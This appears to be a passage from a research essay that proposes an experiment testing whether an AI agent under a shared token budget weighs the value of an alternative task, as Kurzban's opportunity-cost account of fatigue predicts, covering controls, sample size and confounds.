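A test of the opportunity-cost account would have to change the value of the alternative and keep everything else fixed. Suppose an agent has 40,000 tokens for two jobs. It starts by looking for errors in a long program, and each error it finds is worth 5 points throughout. The first few are easy to find, and the rest take more and more work. After it has used 10,000 tokens, the researchers tell it that the second job is worth 10, 50 or 90 points, in a message that is otherwise identical. They then measure how many more tokens it uses on the program before it switches.

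If the agent weighs the alternative, it should switch sooner when the second job is worth 90 points than when it is worth 10. The job's value should make no difference if the agent has only learned to finish before its budget runs out, or if it misjudges how many tokens it has left. If it is misjudging, telling it the correct figure should change when it stops. The researchers would need about 390 runs at each value to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of runs that have switched by a given point.

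Seeing the number might influence the agent regardless of what it represents, so a control group should see the same numbers described as points it has already earned. The test also can't distinguish weighing the alternative from deliberately saving tokens for it. With a shared budget these are equivalent, because a saved token is valuable only for what the agent could do with it later.

Switching sooner would show that the agent responds to opportunity costs, but the agent could do this through ordinary planning. To look for something closer to fatigue, the researchers could tell half the agents that they must use another 10,000 tokens on the program before starting the second job. Planning gives an agent no reason to work worse in the meantime. If Kurzban and colleagues' account applies to the agent, a tempting alternative should draw some of its processing away from the program, so it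 should miss more errors when the second job is worth 90 points. Its written reasoning might also contain plans for the second job, whereas researchers would have to ask a person whether her mind had wandered.
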